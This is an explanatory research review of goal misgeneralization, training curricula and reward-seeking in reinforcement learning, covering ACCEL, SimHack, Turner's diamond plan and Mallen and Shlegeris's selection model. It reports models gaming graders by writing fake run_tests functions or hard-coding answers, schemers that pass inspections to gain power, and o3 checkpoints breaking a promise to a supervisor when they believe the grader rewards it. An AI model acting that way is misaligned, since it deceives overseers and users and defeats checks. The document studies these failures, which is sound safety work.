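Choosing levels by regret prevented goal misgeneralization at shares of distinguishing levels where domain randomization failed. In the corner game, every regret-based method worked when 1% of the underlying mazes were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. At that share, by the same rough count as before, the scoring steps of a run in the corner game would find only about 16 mazes with displaced cheese. ACCEL can still work because it can build many training levels from copies of one such maze, while replay alone can only repeat it.

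Every method had a threshold below which its agents pursued the proxy, except ACCEL with exact regret, which had none in the range tested. Replay with estimated regret was the least robust regret-based method overall. Agents that failed on distinguishing levels still did well on ordinary ones and generally reached the proxy goal, so they failed because of goal misgeneralization, not a lack of skill.

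Average scores can hide positions where an agent fails, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested trained agents in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Agents trained with the better methods reached the cheese in more positions, but some agents still missed it in a few. The test used only one training run per setting.

All of the methods need some source of distinguishing mazes. In the main experiments, ACCEL's alterations never moved the cheese, so when the underlying mixture contained no distinguishing mazes, the store held only mazes with the cheese in the corner, and the mouse learned to go to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried a version in which the last of the 12 alterations put the cheese in a random place. This version filled the store with distinguishing mazes and prevented goal misgeneralization even when the underlying mixture contained none.

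The share of distinguishing mazes, those with the cheese outside the corner, still mattered when an alteration could move the cheese but usually put it back in the corner. In one variant, altered mazes had the cheese outside the corner only as often as mazes in the underlying mixture did. This variant performed worse than the main version, which could not create distinguishing mazes but preserved the ones it found.

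### When the regret estimate fails

ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than plain domain randomization in keys and chests. The adversary did not raise the share of distinguishing levels, and the ability to copy levels seems to have hurt further by duplicating levels that don't distinguish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that the regret estimate depends on at least one attempt having achieved a high return. This seldom happens by chance in levels with 3 chests, compared with 10 in ordinary levels.

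The problem of contrast also affects the program that chooses the levels. Suppose the cheese is 21 steps away, so the best possible return is $0.999^{20} \approx 0.98$. If every attempt so far has gone to the corner and missed the cheese, the highest past return and the current average are both 0. Estimated regret is therefore 0, as it would be for a maze with no way to the cheese, and the estimate gives no basis for keeping the level. If a single attempt then reaches the cheese by chance after 60 steps, the highest past return rises to 0.94, and the level becomes one of the most valuable in the store. Until then, the adversary's error $\delta$ in the theorem can be almost as large as the return itself.

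Other scores have the same gap. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* selects levels by learnability, which favours levels that the agent sometimes solves but hasn't mastered. A level that a corner-seeking mouse always fails has no learnability, even if it would be easy for a mouse that went to the cheese. *PACE* (2026) scores levels by how much they change the policy's weights, but reward can't change the weights much if every attempt at a level goes the same way. These scores avoid wasting time on levels that the agent can't yet learn from, but they will select a separating level only while the agent still sometimes does the right thing there. This is one more reason to include such levels early or to explore in them.

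### What the guarantee takes for granted

The guarantee covers only the levels that the adversary can choose, so these must include levels that separate the concept from its correlate. In the T-Maze, the trained agent that forgets its signal still earns full reward for both signals, so an adversary that could choose only the colour of the signal would find no regret. If it could also choose the starting cell, or add ice, it would find high regret as soon as the agent landed in the wrong row. Designers don't have to know the correlate, but they do have to let the adversary vary something that separates it from the concept.

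The policy must also be able to tell which level it is in. Suppose some mazes have two closed doors with the cheese behind one of them, and the mouse gets a single try with no clue. Whatever it does, its regret averages at least 0.5 over an even mixture of the two cases. The adversary can keep selecting these mazes indefinitely, although the mouse can learn nothing from them, and ignore mazes with displaced cheese where the regret is 0.4. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for such environments. Its bound is looser by the difference between the unavoidable regret in the worst mixture of levels and in the levels met after training. They suggest that a refined objective could address this problem.

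The most demanding assumption is that the reward is correct in the cases that separate the concept from its correlates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold. Designers are least likely to have checked the reward in rare cases. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that even supposedly verifiable rewards for language models have flaws. Math graders can misread an answer and usually don't check the intermediate steps, and code graders rely on a limited set of tests.

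Regret-based selection could magnify such flaws as readily as it magnifies a displaced cheese, because it measures regret against the reward as computed. Suppose the tests for 0.5% of coding tasks are so weak that a program which prints a few fixed outputs passes them, and that these tasks are too hard for the model to solve honestly. With random sampling, they make up 0.5% of training. An adversary with exact regret would present them as often as possible until the model learned the trick, because the model earns 0 on them and another policy could earn 1. If regret were estimated from past attempts, this would start once a single attempt had found the flaw.

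### Separating cases for language models

Two experiments from 2026 extend the fixed-environment findings to language models. The one in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) closely parallels CoinRun. It used GRPO to train models on 1,266 school mathematics problems converted to multiple-choice questions. In one version of the training set, the correct answer was always option A. The reward was right for every question, but choosing A earned as much as solving the problem.

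On 135 new questions with the options shuffled, many of the smaller models chose A more than 90% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B scored 31%, but 82% after training on shuffled options. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family mostly kept solving the problems. They may already have answered so many questions correctly that reward had little left to reinforce. However, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar found that size alone did not predict which models would be affected.

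Some models still worked out the right answer but chose another option. In one example, the biased Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated a price difference of 2 dollars, which was option D, but chose A. By one measure, this model's reasoning supported the correct answer but its choice was wrong on about 66% of questions, compared with 6% after training on shuffled options. The bias toward A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A about 77% of the time, up from 27%.

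Shuffling the options puts the correct answer somewhere other than A in three questions out of four, and those questions distinguish answering correctly from choosing A. This is an easy remedy when used from the start of training, but it was less reliable as a repair. After 200 further training steps with shuffled options, some models recovered, while two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the questions in other subjects. This may be partly because GRPO learns by comparing attempts, and a model that chooses A every time gives it nothing to compare.

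Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, measured how many counterexamples a language model needs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. In the first run, every factual question carried an instruction to put the final answer between certain tags, and no mathematics problem did. The model learned to treat this irrelevant instruction as a cue to search. Yang and colleagues then varied the share of questions with the cue that were mathematics problems, and measured how much the cue raised the rate of pointless searches on two sets of mathematics problems:

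| Mathematics problems among training questions with the cue | Extra searches on DeepMath, in percentage points | Extra searches on GSM8K, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 20% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 30% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 40% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect persisted with 20% counterexamples and vanished with 30%, far more than the grid worlds needed. One likely reason is that a pointless search barely reduces the reward, even in a separating case, because the model can ignore the results and still answer correctly. Training also lasted only 30 steps. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once and varied the share of counterexamples for only one cue, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

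They also tried penalizing unnecessary tool calls instead of adding counterexamples. A second language model judged whether each call was necessary, and the reward fell by 0.5 for each one that wasn't. Unnecessary searches then dropped to almost zero, even when the cue appeared only with factual questions. However, they report results for this penalty only on mathematics problems, where a model that had stopped searching altogether would look just as good.

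Researchers are also starting to generate training environments for language models automatically. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes systems in which a language model uses data on an agent's weaknesses to create new tasks that target them. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the environments and the policies that act in them, and the two compete in a game. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) traces this work to regret-based design and describes its shared principle as finding environments neither too easy nor too hard for the current policy.

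These systems are designed to make agents more capable, but a harder task does not necessarily separate a concept from its correlates. In the multiple-choice experiment, a generator could have written harder and harder problems while always listing the correct answer first, and every problem would have rewarded choosing A. Similarly, ACCEL's altered mazes rewarded going to the corner when no alteration could move the cheese.

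## The order of training and which distinctions come first

A policy can keep following the correlate even after training on plenty of separating levels if those levels come too late. Once it has settled on running right, it almost never goes for a displaced coin, so it stops generating the contrasting experience that would correct it. The curriculum, meaning the order and proportions in which a learner is given its training tasks, can therefore determine which distinctions get tested by reward. Choosing levels by regret produces a curriculum automatically, but in many runs designers fix the order in advance or leave it to chance.

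### The same levels in two orders

Suppose a run has 50,000 episodes. In 1,000 of them, the separating levels, the coin is on a platform, and going for it earns 1 while running right earns 0. The other 49,000 are ordinary levels, where running straight to the end earns 0.015 more than looking around for the coin. As before, one number $z$ controls the choice, and the policy goes for the coin with probability $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which starts at 50%. With a step size of 1, a separating level raises $z$ by $q(1-q)$ on average, and an ordinary level lowers it by $0.015 \cdot q(1-q)$.

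Both changes contain the factor $q(1-q)$, which drops out if we track this quantity instead of $z$:

$$F(z) = 2z + e^{z} - e^{-z}$$

The slope of $F$ is $1/(q(1-q))$, so on average each separating level adds about 1 to $F$ and each ordinary level subtracts about 0.015, whatever the current policy. If we consider only these average updates, the total is $1{,}000 - 735 = 265$ in any order, which corresponds to going for the coin 99.6% of the time.

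But an actual run learns from samples. If the designers spread the separating levels evenly, the policy goes for the coin in about half of the early ones, and its preference for the coin grows from there. If they put all 1,000 at the end, the ordinary levels will already have cut $q$ to about 0.14%, or one attempt in 723, and the policy has a 25% chance of never going for the coin in the last 1,000 episodes. Each success multiplies the odds of going for the coin by at most 2.7, so the policy needs several, and in about half of the runs with this ordering it would still prefer running right at the end.

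Smaller steps narrow the gap. With a step size of 0.1, the ordinary levels leave $q$ at about 1.5%, and the late levels usually repair the policy. The example also represents the whole habit as one number, unlike a real network. Still, it fits the earlier multiple-choice experiment, where shuffling the options worked when done from the start of training but was unreliable as a later repair.

### How order affects reward hacking

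*SimHack* tested the effect of order with 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode programming problems. The runs used two language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, and 33 training recipes that differed in the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem, the learning rate and other settings.

In most runs, the prompt said a function called run_tests would evaluate the solution but did not show that function, so a model could write its own run_tests that accepted almost anything. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing either the real tests or the model's own. In the remaining 20 runs, the model could instead hard-code the answers to the examples in the prompt. The researchers labelled each attempt as correct, hacking or other, and defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts were hacking.

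The rate of hacking before training did not determine the onset of hacking during training. One policy that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach the halfway mark than another that hacked less. The order of the training problems had a large effect. Starting with the problems the model already solved most often brought the onset forward compared with many of the alternatives. Using 32 or 64 attempts per problem instead of 16, as discussed earlier, also brought it forward.

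*SimHack* suggests that training on easy problems first leaves the hard problems until late, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. The arithmetic of GRPO supports this. A hack earns the same reward as an honest solution, so both get the same advantage within a group of attempts. If a hack is the only success in a group of 16, its advantage is 3.87, as an honest solution's would be. If eight other attempts solve the problem honestly, the hack and the honest solutions each get 0.88.

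The simulator that gives *SimHack* its name predicts these dynamics without training the model. For each problem it stores a row of three probabilities, for correct, hacking and other. At each simulated step it draws attempts from these probabilities, scores them relative to their group as GRPO does, and updates the whole table $S$:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

Here $B_t$ is the batch of simulated outcomes and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens tendencies that a problem already has. The term $\beta$ adds new ones, so a hack on one problem can raise the chance of hacking on others where it has never occurred. The implementation applies this rule to log-odds. If $\Delta_t$ is the change in log-odds since the start of training and $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate, then, apart from a smoothing term,

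$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1 + \eta_t A_t) \odot \Delta_t + \eta_t b_t$$

The simulator computes $A_t$ and $b_t$ from the batch, using a few numbers for each problem that describe how strongly it influences the others and how strongly they influence it. The researchers fitted these numbers to ten runs of the smaller model, then predicted the onset for eight recipes with the larger one. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe.

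They then used the simulator to compare curricula over the same problems, picked four promising orders of their own design and trained real models on them. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than under four comparison orders: random, easiest first, most hackable first and most hackable last. Honest accuracy before hacking began was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. Some of the comparison orders brought hacking on early, so the gain over a random order alone may be smaller.

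These curricula delayed hacking but did not remove the incentive for it, because the loophole stayed open and still earned full reward. The labels also describe only behaviour. A model that rarely hacks at some step may have learned to solve the problem, or it may have learned to pass the check and not yet found the easier way to do so. The simulator has no variable for this difference, so its success shows that training order affects which behaviour reward amplifies first, but not whether it affects which concept the network forms.

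Training on easy tasks before hard ones has advantages for performance. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two sizes of language model in five environments, including web shopping and a simulated household. Easy-first order gave better overall scores than hard-first order in nine of ten comparisons, by at most 3.7 points, and beat a mixture in seven. A team that chose its curriculum by such scores could adopt an order that also speeds up reward hacking in environments with a loophole.

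### A proposal to fix the concept early

If early habits shape later data, designers could try to instil the right habit first. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner works through such a plan in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). The goal is an AI that makes many diamonds. Turner chose diamonds because they are simpler to specify than human values.

In the plan, pretraining on a lot of data gives the network a concept of diamonds, and imitating people teaches it to move around, sometimes towards diamonds. Reinforcement learning then rewards the AI for approaching a diamond and penalizes it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs, a shiny white object or some other small object. In these separating situations, the penalty for the sapphire discourages "approach gems", the one for the chairs discourages "approach objects" and the one for the white object discourages "approach shiny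 things". Turner adds that designers could inspect the network's internal features and adjust the scenes until only the diamond feature predicts the reward.

Turner wants this early training to happen before the AI knows that it is in training. At that stage it can't approach the right objects merely to avoid having its goals changed, so its behaviour shows what motivates it. Harder tasks follow, such as chess games and mazes, each ending with a diamond and a reward. Because the concept of a diamond already guides the decisions that earn reward, Turner expects training to keep strengthening it and to strengthen rival concepts only a little. Eventually the AI becomes able to think about its own training and, because it cares about diamonds, tries to preserve that goal.

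The companion essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes a similar claim about reward. Turner expects an AI to form goals about its tasks before it forms any about reward, and he advises keeping a reward button out of its reach until the AI can predict what pressing the button would do to it.

However, if every task in the later stage of the plan ends beside a diamond, "finish the task" and "reach a diamond" call for the same actions, so reward no longer depends on which one the agent has learned. The T-Maze agents stopped using the signal in this situation, once they could act correctly from their location alone. Those were small networks without pretraining, but their behaviour suggests that contrasts like the sapphire one would have to continue throughout the curriculum.

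### Soares's objection and the replies

Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, criticized the plan in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022). Shard theory, which Turner helped develop, is the view that training builds many separate drives, each active in certain situations. Soares argues that simple training around diamonds produces a robot that moves towards diamonds but never learns to think. Tasks that require thinking would reward other things, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently, and the AI might come to value those for their own sake.

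Soares also expects the AI to pick up drives towards glittering things, cut stones or being near a diamond. A capable AI would at some point examine its drives and resolve the conflicts between them, and Soares doubts that the outcome would favour diamonds. A person who enjoys mocking rivals but feels faintly uneasy about it may side with the unease after thinking it over. So the strength of a drive during training is a poor guide to whether the AI keeps it.

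Turner replied that the chess games and mazes do require thinking, and that other drives may exist alongside the one for diamonds without replacing it. Turner agreed that the diamond drive might not form properly and called this one of the main ways the plan could fail, but considers it a research question rather than a fatal flaw.

Another commenter pointed out that reflection is a situation like any other, so designers could prompt the AI to reflect during training and reward it for concluding in favour of more diamonds. As with other behaviour, this would work only if the AI sometimes reached that conclusion and sometimes didn't, and if the reward depended on the conclusion it acted on rather than the one it stated.

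A commenter also suggested training very many AIs with varied early experience to learn which variations steer their goals, but worried that the AIs that seemed better might only be better liars. *SimHack* did something similar for visible hacking, where a program can label each attempt, but goals can't be labeled this way. Neither Turner nor Soares tested the plan, so their disagreement rests on arguments about how training works.

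### Does training end in the same place anyway?

Turner's plan needs early training to have a lasting effect. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) calls this property path dependence and defines it as the sensitivity of a trained model's behaviour to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, structures that the network forms early survive, and a check halfway through training predicts the final result. If it is low, later training replaces early structures with more efficient ones and different training paths produce much the same model, so early training about diamonds would have little lasting effect.

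Hebbar and Hubinger did not take a side, and readers offered evidence for both. One reported that language models of many sizes form "induction heads", components that continue repeated patterns in text, at about the same point in training. Another noted that reinforcement learning runs with different random seeds often give quite different results. Even if ordinary runs agree, that is weak evidence against Turner's plan, because deliberately influencing a network early in training could produce results that random variation almost never does.

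A commenter on Turner's post called path dependence the plan's main tool but doubted that it holds in very large networks. Each update changes a larger network less, so the combined effect of the updates is close to the sum of their separate effects, which does not depend on order. The commenter added that developers usually train larger networks on more data, which could restore path dependence. Turner replied that in on-policy learning, exploration determines which rewards the policy encounters. The coin example supports both points. The average updates add up to the same total in either order, but a policy that has settled on running right may never sample the action that would change it.

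### Primacy bias and what followed

The best-known early evidence that first experiences can do lasting harm is in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022). They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, using an off-policy method that stores past experience. In one condition, the network received 100,000 updates on its first 100 data points before normal training resumed. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

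In another experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. When the researchers gave its stored data to a freshly initialized network, that network learned quickly and approached the best possible performance, so the data was good enough but the first network could no longer learn from it. Periodically resetting part or all of the network while keeping the stored experience helped. On a set of control tasks, resets raised the same method's average score, excluding extremes, from 501 to 656.

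This problem differs from that of the settled CoinRun policy, whose network might learn well from coin runs but whose data contains none. Resets are also less suited to on-policy methods. They worked because the stored data survived them, and emptying the store at intervals badly hurt performance. An on-policy method has no store, so a reset network would have to rediscover everything by acting.

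*Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) later looked for primacy bias in language models. It trained a model 200 times on one small batch before giving it the rest of the data, and found lasting damage to later learning. Nobody would train that way in practice, as with Nikishin and colleagues' heavy early training, so the experiment shows that the damage is possible but not how common it is.

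Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, tested the effect of size directly. They trained small image classifiers first on pictures with random labels, then mostly on correctly labelled ones. Narrow networks ended up worse than networks of the same size that started on the correct labels, but the gap shrank sharply with width, and order made almost no difference for the widest networks. This supports the doubts about Turner's plan.

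Harwani and Zheng's results with language models also support the commenter's caveat. The models had 100 million to 1 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on more data. Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up worse at English than models trained on English throughout. Some of this gap may exist because the first group saw less English, though Harwani and Zheng judged each half of training long enough for learning to level off. Replacing 30% of updates throughout training with samples of the later English data reduced the gap in billion-weight models. Mixing in separating levels from the start follows the same principle.

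In reinforcement learning on language models, the most influential early data may be the pretraining data. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then continued with GRPO. The more uneven the mix of digits in the first stage, the longer the network took to master the rare ones. Training on the rare digits at first raised the share of images that the network could classify correctly in several attempts, but continued training lowered it again because the network forgot the common digits. This decline did not occur in networks that started GRPO from random weights.

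Nguyen and colleagues also found that language models trained this way stay so close to their starting point that a linear approximation often describes them well. The commenter's argument then implies that the order of the reinforcement learning data should matter little. But the approximation only describes how a network responds to the data it is given, and in on-policy training the network also produces that data.

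Order can also affect a model in ways that test scores don't measure. Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, fine-tuned a language model on a fixed set of problems whose solutions followed two conventions, both correct. With a learning rate that decayed to zero, the share of answers in one convention varied by no more than about 4 percentage points across eight intermediate orders. With a constant rate, it varied by 22 points across the same orders. Teaching one convention completely before the other moved the share to 87% even with decay. Combined accuracy in the two conventions varied by less than 10% across all the orders, so a test that accepted either convention would have shown little effect of order.

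The learning-rate schedule may therefore explain some of the disagreement about whether order matters, at least for fixed data. The *SimHack* runs also used a decaying learning rate, yet order greatly changed their behaviour. This fits the idea that on-policy training has another source of path dependence.

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) describes a closer test for reinforcement learning, using pairs of identical copies of small language models. One copy's rewards depended on its answers, while the other received the first copy's rewards whatever it answered. Schulz borrowed this design from experiments on learned helplessness in animals. When both copies then learned a new task, the one whose answers had mattered learned faster in every pair. This held even when both copies trained on the same fixed answers in the same order and received the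 same number of rewards. Schulz notes that an ordinary evaluation may not reveal the difference.

These experiments measure learning speed or performance, whereas Turner's plan needs a chosen disposition to last. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies whether dispositions last, using a simple theoretical learner that counts how often its environment has rewarded completing a task and how often it has rewarded obeying a rule. The paper proves that the longer the learner's experience of rule-following, the more training on the task alone it takes to reverse the effect.

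If the learner has seen 1,000 cases that rewarded the rule, it needs about 1,000 task-only cases before it breaks the rule half the time. After 100, it breaks the rule in about 9% of cases, so a disposition can hold in most cases and still fail regularly. If the learner remembers only its last 200 cases, it breaks the rule half the time after just 100 task-only cases. Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks, and the results suggest that memory matters there too, but they do not claim that the same mechanism governs deployed language models.

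## Goals that earn the same reward in every training situation

Levels that separate getting the coin from running right can remove the goal of running right, because only the coin earns reward. They can't remove the goal of doing whatever the grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores the policy's actions, such as a set of tests for a computer program or a second model that marks answers. If the designers move the coin, the reward moves with it, and a policy with this goal follows the reward.

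*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A policy can earn high reward without being reward-seeking. A CoinRun agent, for example, presumably doesn't represent a grader at all. Some language models reason openly about their graders. On tests designed to bring this out, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved partway through training, discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at it in 39–42%.

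### Why more situations don't help

In the earlier formula for the push towards the intended action, $d \cdot q(1-q) \cdot \Delta$, designers can look for situations in which the reward difference $\Delta$ is large and positive, as long as the rival goal is a correlate such as the right-hand end. But a reward-seeking policy picks the action that the grader rewards most. If its beliefs about the grader are correct, no other action can earn more, so

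$$\Delta \le 0 \quad \text{in every situation.}$$

Better exploration, better levels and earlier training can change $d$ and $q$, but they can't make $\Delta$ positive. In the terms of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the proxy reward $\tilde R$ here is the same function as the reward $R$, so every level is non-distinguishing. The policy's regret is zero on every level, so an adversary that searches for high-regret levels has no basis for choosing between levels.

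A reward-seeking policy can lose reward if it is mistaken about the grader. Suppose a model believes that its program will be tested only on the two examples in the prompt, when there are twenty hidden tests. It takes a shortcut that handles only those two examples, the program fails, and training discourages the shortcut. But the model can avoid the penalty next time by correcting its belief about the tests, without changing its goal.

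### When the grader is right, wrong or absent

Suppose a customer asks a model for a program, and the model's reward depends on whether the program passes a set of tests. If programs pass the tests exactly when they do what the customer wants, serving the customer and passing the tests lead to the same program. Training on more tasks like this would not separate the two goals.

Suppose one test expects the wrong output. A program that does what the customer asked fails, while a program written to fit the faulty test passes. This is a separating situation, but its reward favours the rival goal. Regret-based training assumes that reward is correct in the separating levels, and that assumption is false here.

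A few such tasks can have a large effect because tasks with sound tests don't affect what the model does when a test is wrong. In the coin example, the ordinary levels did affect the model's choice. Suppose the model faces the same two-way choice as in that example, with the same step size, and let $q$ be the chance that it follows the customer's wishes when a test is wrong. If $q$ starts at 50% and 500 of 50,000 tasks have a faulty test, the average updates reduce $q$ to about 0.2%. Ten faulty tasks would reduce it to about 13%.

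If designers notice the problem, they can repair the test so that training no longer favours the rival goal. The repair doesn't remove the goal from a model that already has it, because that model will write a program that passes the repaired test.

Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, changes the instructions to fit the reward. The designers tell the model during training that writing to the tests is acceptable, so a model that follows instructions also earns full reward. This can leave unwanted behaviour tied to the instruction. In an experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on answers that another model had written under such an instruction. When later prompts included the same instruction, 18.4% of its answers were misaligned.

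The two goals can also lead to different behaviour when there is no grader, for example when the model maintains a company's software and nobody scores the work. Højmark and colleagues point out that the approval a reward-seeker was pursuing is then undefined. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that it may act as though it could still be in training, and so behave much as it did there. But this is a guess, and if it is wrong, designers can't use reward to correct the behaviour, because attaching a reward to the situation would give it a grader again.

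### Which motivations does training select?

Mallen and Shlegeris built their behavioral selection model to predict which goals survive this kind of training. In their account, reinforcement learning strengthens the computations in a network that led to rewarded actions, so a motivation gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets it selected. They define a motivation for X as a tendency to choose actions that the AI believes will lead to X, where X can be anything from long-term power to a closing bracket after every opening one. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply that any part of the network corresponds to the motivation.

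To make predictions, they draw a graph of causes and effects. A coding agent's actions determine how many tests pass and how a reward model scores the code. Those two numbers determine the reward, which determines how much influence a motivation has once developers deploy the AI. That influence in turn affects what happens in the world. To judge a motivation, they place its goal on the graph and ask whether pursuing that goal would also increase the motivation's influence.

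Whether training distinguishes between two goals can depend on what the agent is able to do. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the file where the developers log rewards. If it can only get one by passing tests, acting on this motivation earns reward, and training strengthens it. If the agent can edit the file directly, it may do so and neglect the tests, in which case training will weaken the motivation.

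In this simplified graph, reward alone determines influence, and three kinds of motivation are maximally fit, meaning that no other motivation would be selected more strongly. AIs with one of these kinds, called fitness-seekers, pursue their own selection or something that closely causes it. They include reward-seekers and AIs that want influence in deployment for its own sake. Mallen and Shlegeris consider fitness-seekers in one sense more controllable than schemers, because they will probably keep responding to whatever pressures they face, although they still pose risks.

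Schemers want something that results from being selected. For example, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run has a reason to earn high reward in training, because this helps it reach deployment, where it can gain power. Almost any long-term goal could lead to the same behaviour in training. People often consider schemers the most dangerous kind because they are likely to seek power in deployment.

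A kludge is a mixture of narrower motivations that together produce the highest reward. An AI might be motivated to pass the tests, to write comments that the reward model likes, and to exploit a particular loophole. None of these motivations requires the AI to represent the grader. Mallen and Shlegeris doubt that kludges will be extremely piecemeal, because an AI that lacks a suitable narrow motivation for a new environment does better by relying on a more general one. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one narrow motivation for each may be enough.

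AIs with these motivations respond differently to what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which developers credibly offer the AI high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A reward-seeker accepts, while an AI that wants influence in deployment declines because accepting would prompt the developers to retrain it. Developers use tests and audits to decide what to deploy, which adds a selection pressure that the simple graph leaves out. This pressure works against reward-seekers but may favour competent schemers, who have a strong reason to pass inspections.

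### Priors and what the model leaves out

The motivation the developers intended generally does not earn the most reward, because it loses reward wherever the grader is wrong. Training may still produce it, because training never optimizes behaviour completely and may never sample some of the hacks it would reward. The outcome therefore also depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, a loose term for everything other than reward that makes some motivations more likely than others. They compare the process to updating a probability on evidence.

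Suppose the intended motivation would be 50 times as likely as reward-seeking if the rewards favoured neither, and the faulty tasks favour reward-seeking by a factor of 10. The intended motivation is then still five times as likely. If the grader is never wrong, the factor is 1 and the odds stay at 50 to 1, however many tasks the designers add.

The priors favour different motivations. Simplicity may favour fitness-seeking and scheming, because a single goal covers every situation. Counting favours schemers, because a vast number of long-term goals lead to scheming. Speed favours kludges, because following a habit takes less reasoning than planning. A schemer that only needs to earn reward might become a reward-seeker as its unused long-term goal fades. Intended motivations could be favoured because the model has often encountered descriptions of them. Mallen and Shlegeris do not quantify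 any of these effects.

Mallen later explained why it matters which motivations an AI has, even though all the maximally fit ones produce the same behavior in training. If a general desire for reward causes a reward hack, a more capable AI with that desire might find new and more dangerous ways to get reward. If the hack is one habit in a kludge, it probably won't generalize that way. Mallen also acknowledged that the model omits the kind of reflection Soares described, which is an important gap because such reflection might be the main influence on an AI's motivations. As AIs gain memory and communicate with each other, motivations may also spread among them during deployment, much as culture spreads among people.

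### Changing what the model believes

If no environment can separate the intended goal from reward-seeking, a researcher can change what the model believes about its grader. Stating in the prompt that the grader and the user want different things doesn't work well, because a capable model may not believe it or may recognize a test. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a model decided to side with users because graders would reward that choice.

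Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore put the belief into the model by further training. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as style guides, meeting transcripts and news articles, set in a world where the belief is true. Then they trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions, each on about 20 million tokens. In one version, OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores for list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other, the scoring and the users' preference are reversed. The documents described only how the grader scores code and what users prefer, never how an AI responds, so that a model could not get the result by imitation.

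Both copies then solved the same programming tasks. Let $p_1$ be the share of solutions with comprehensions from the copy that believes the grader rewards them, and $p_2$ the share from the other copy. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive value means the model sided with the grader over the users. The logarithms keep the measure from flattening near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 96% counts about as much as one from 50% to 73%.

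The experiment needs two authorities that want opposite things. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs about one authority at a time, and models shifted by roughly the same amount whichever authority it was. The reasoning transcripts showed why. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must want them too. When the documents describe the grader and the users as wanting opposite things, a model can't explain siding with the grader as a way of serving the users.

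To check the method, they trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it leaned slightly towards the grader for the version trained to please users, possibly because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its target least well.

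### How reward-seeking changed during training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three features of coding style and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, preference for the grader over each of the other authorities rose during the run. Preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more responsive to authorities in general. The rise was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on some of the others.

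Coding style is harmless, so they also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
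|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

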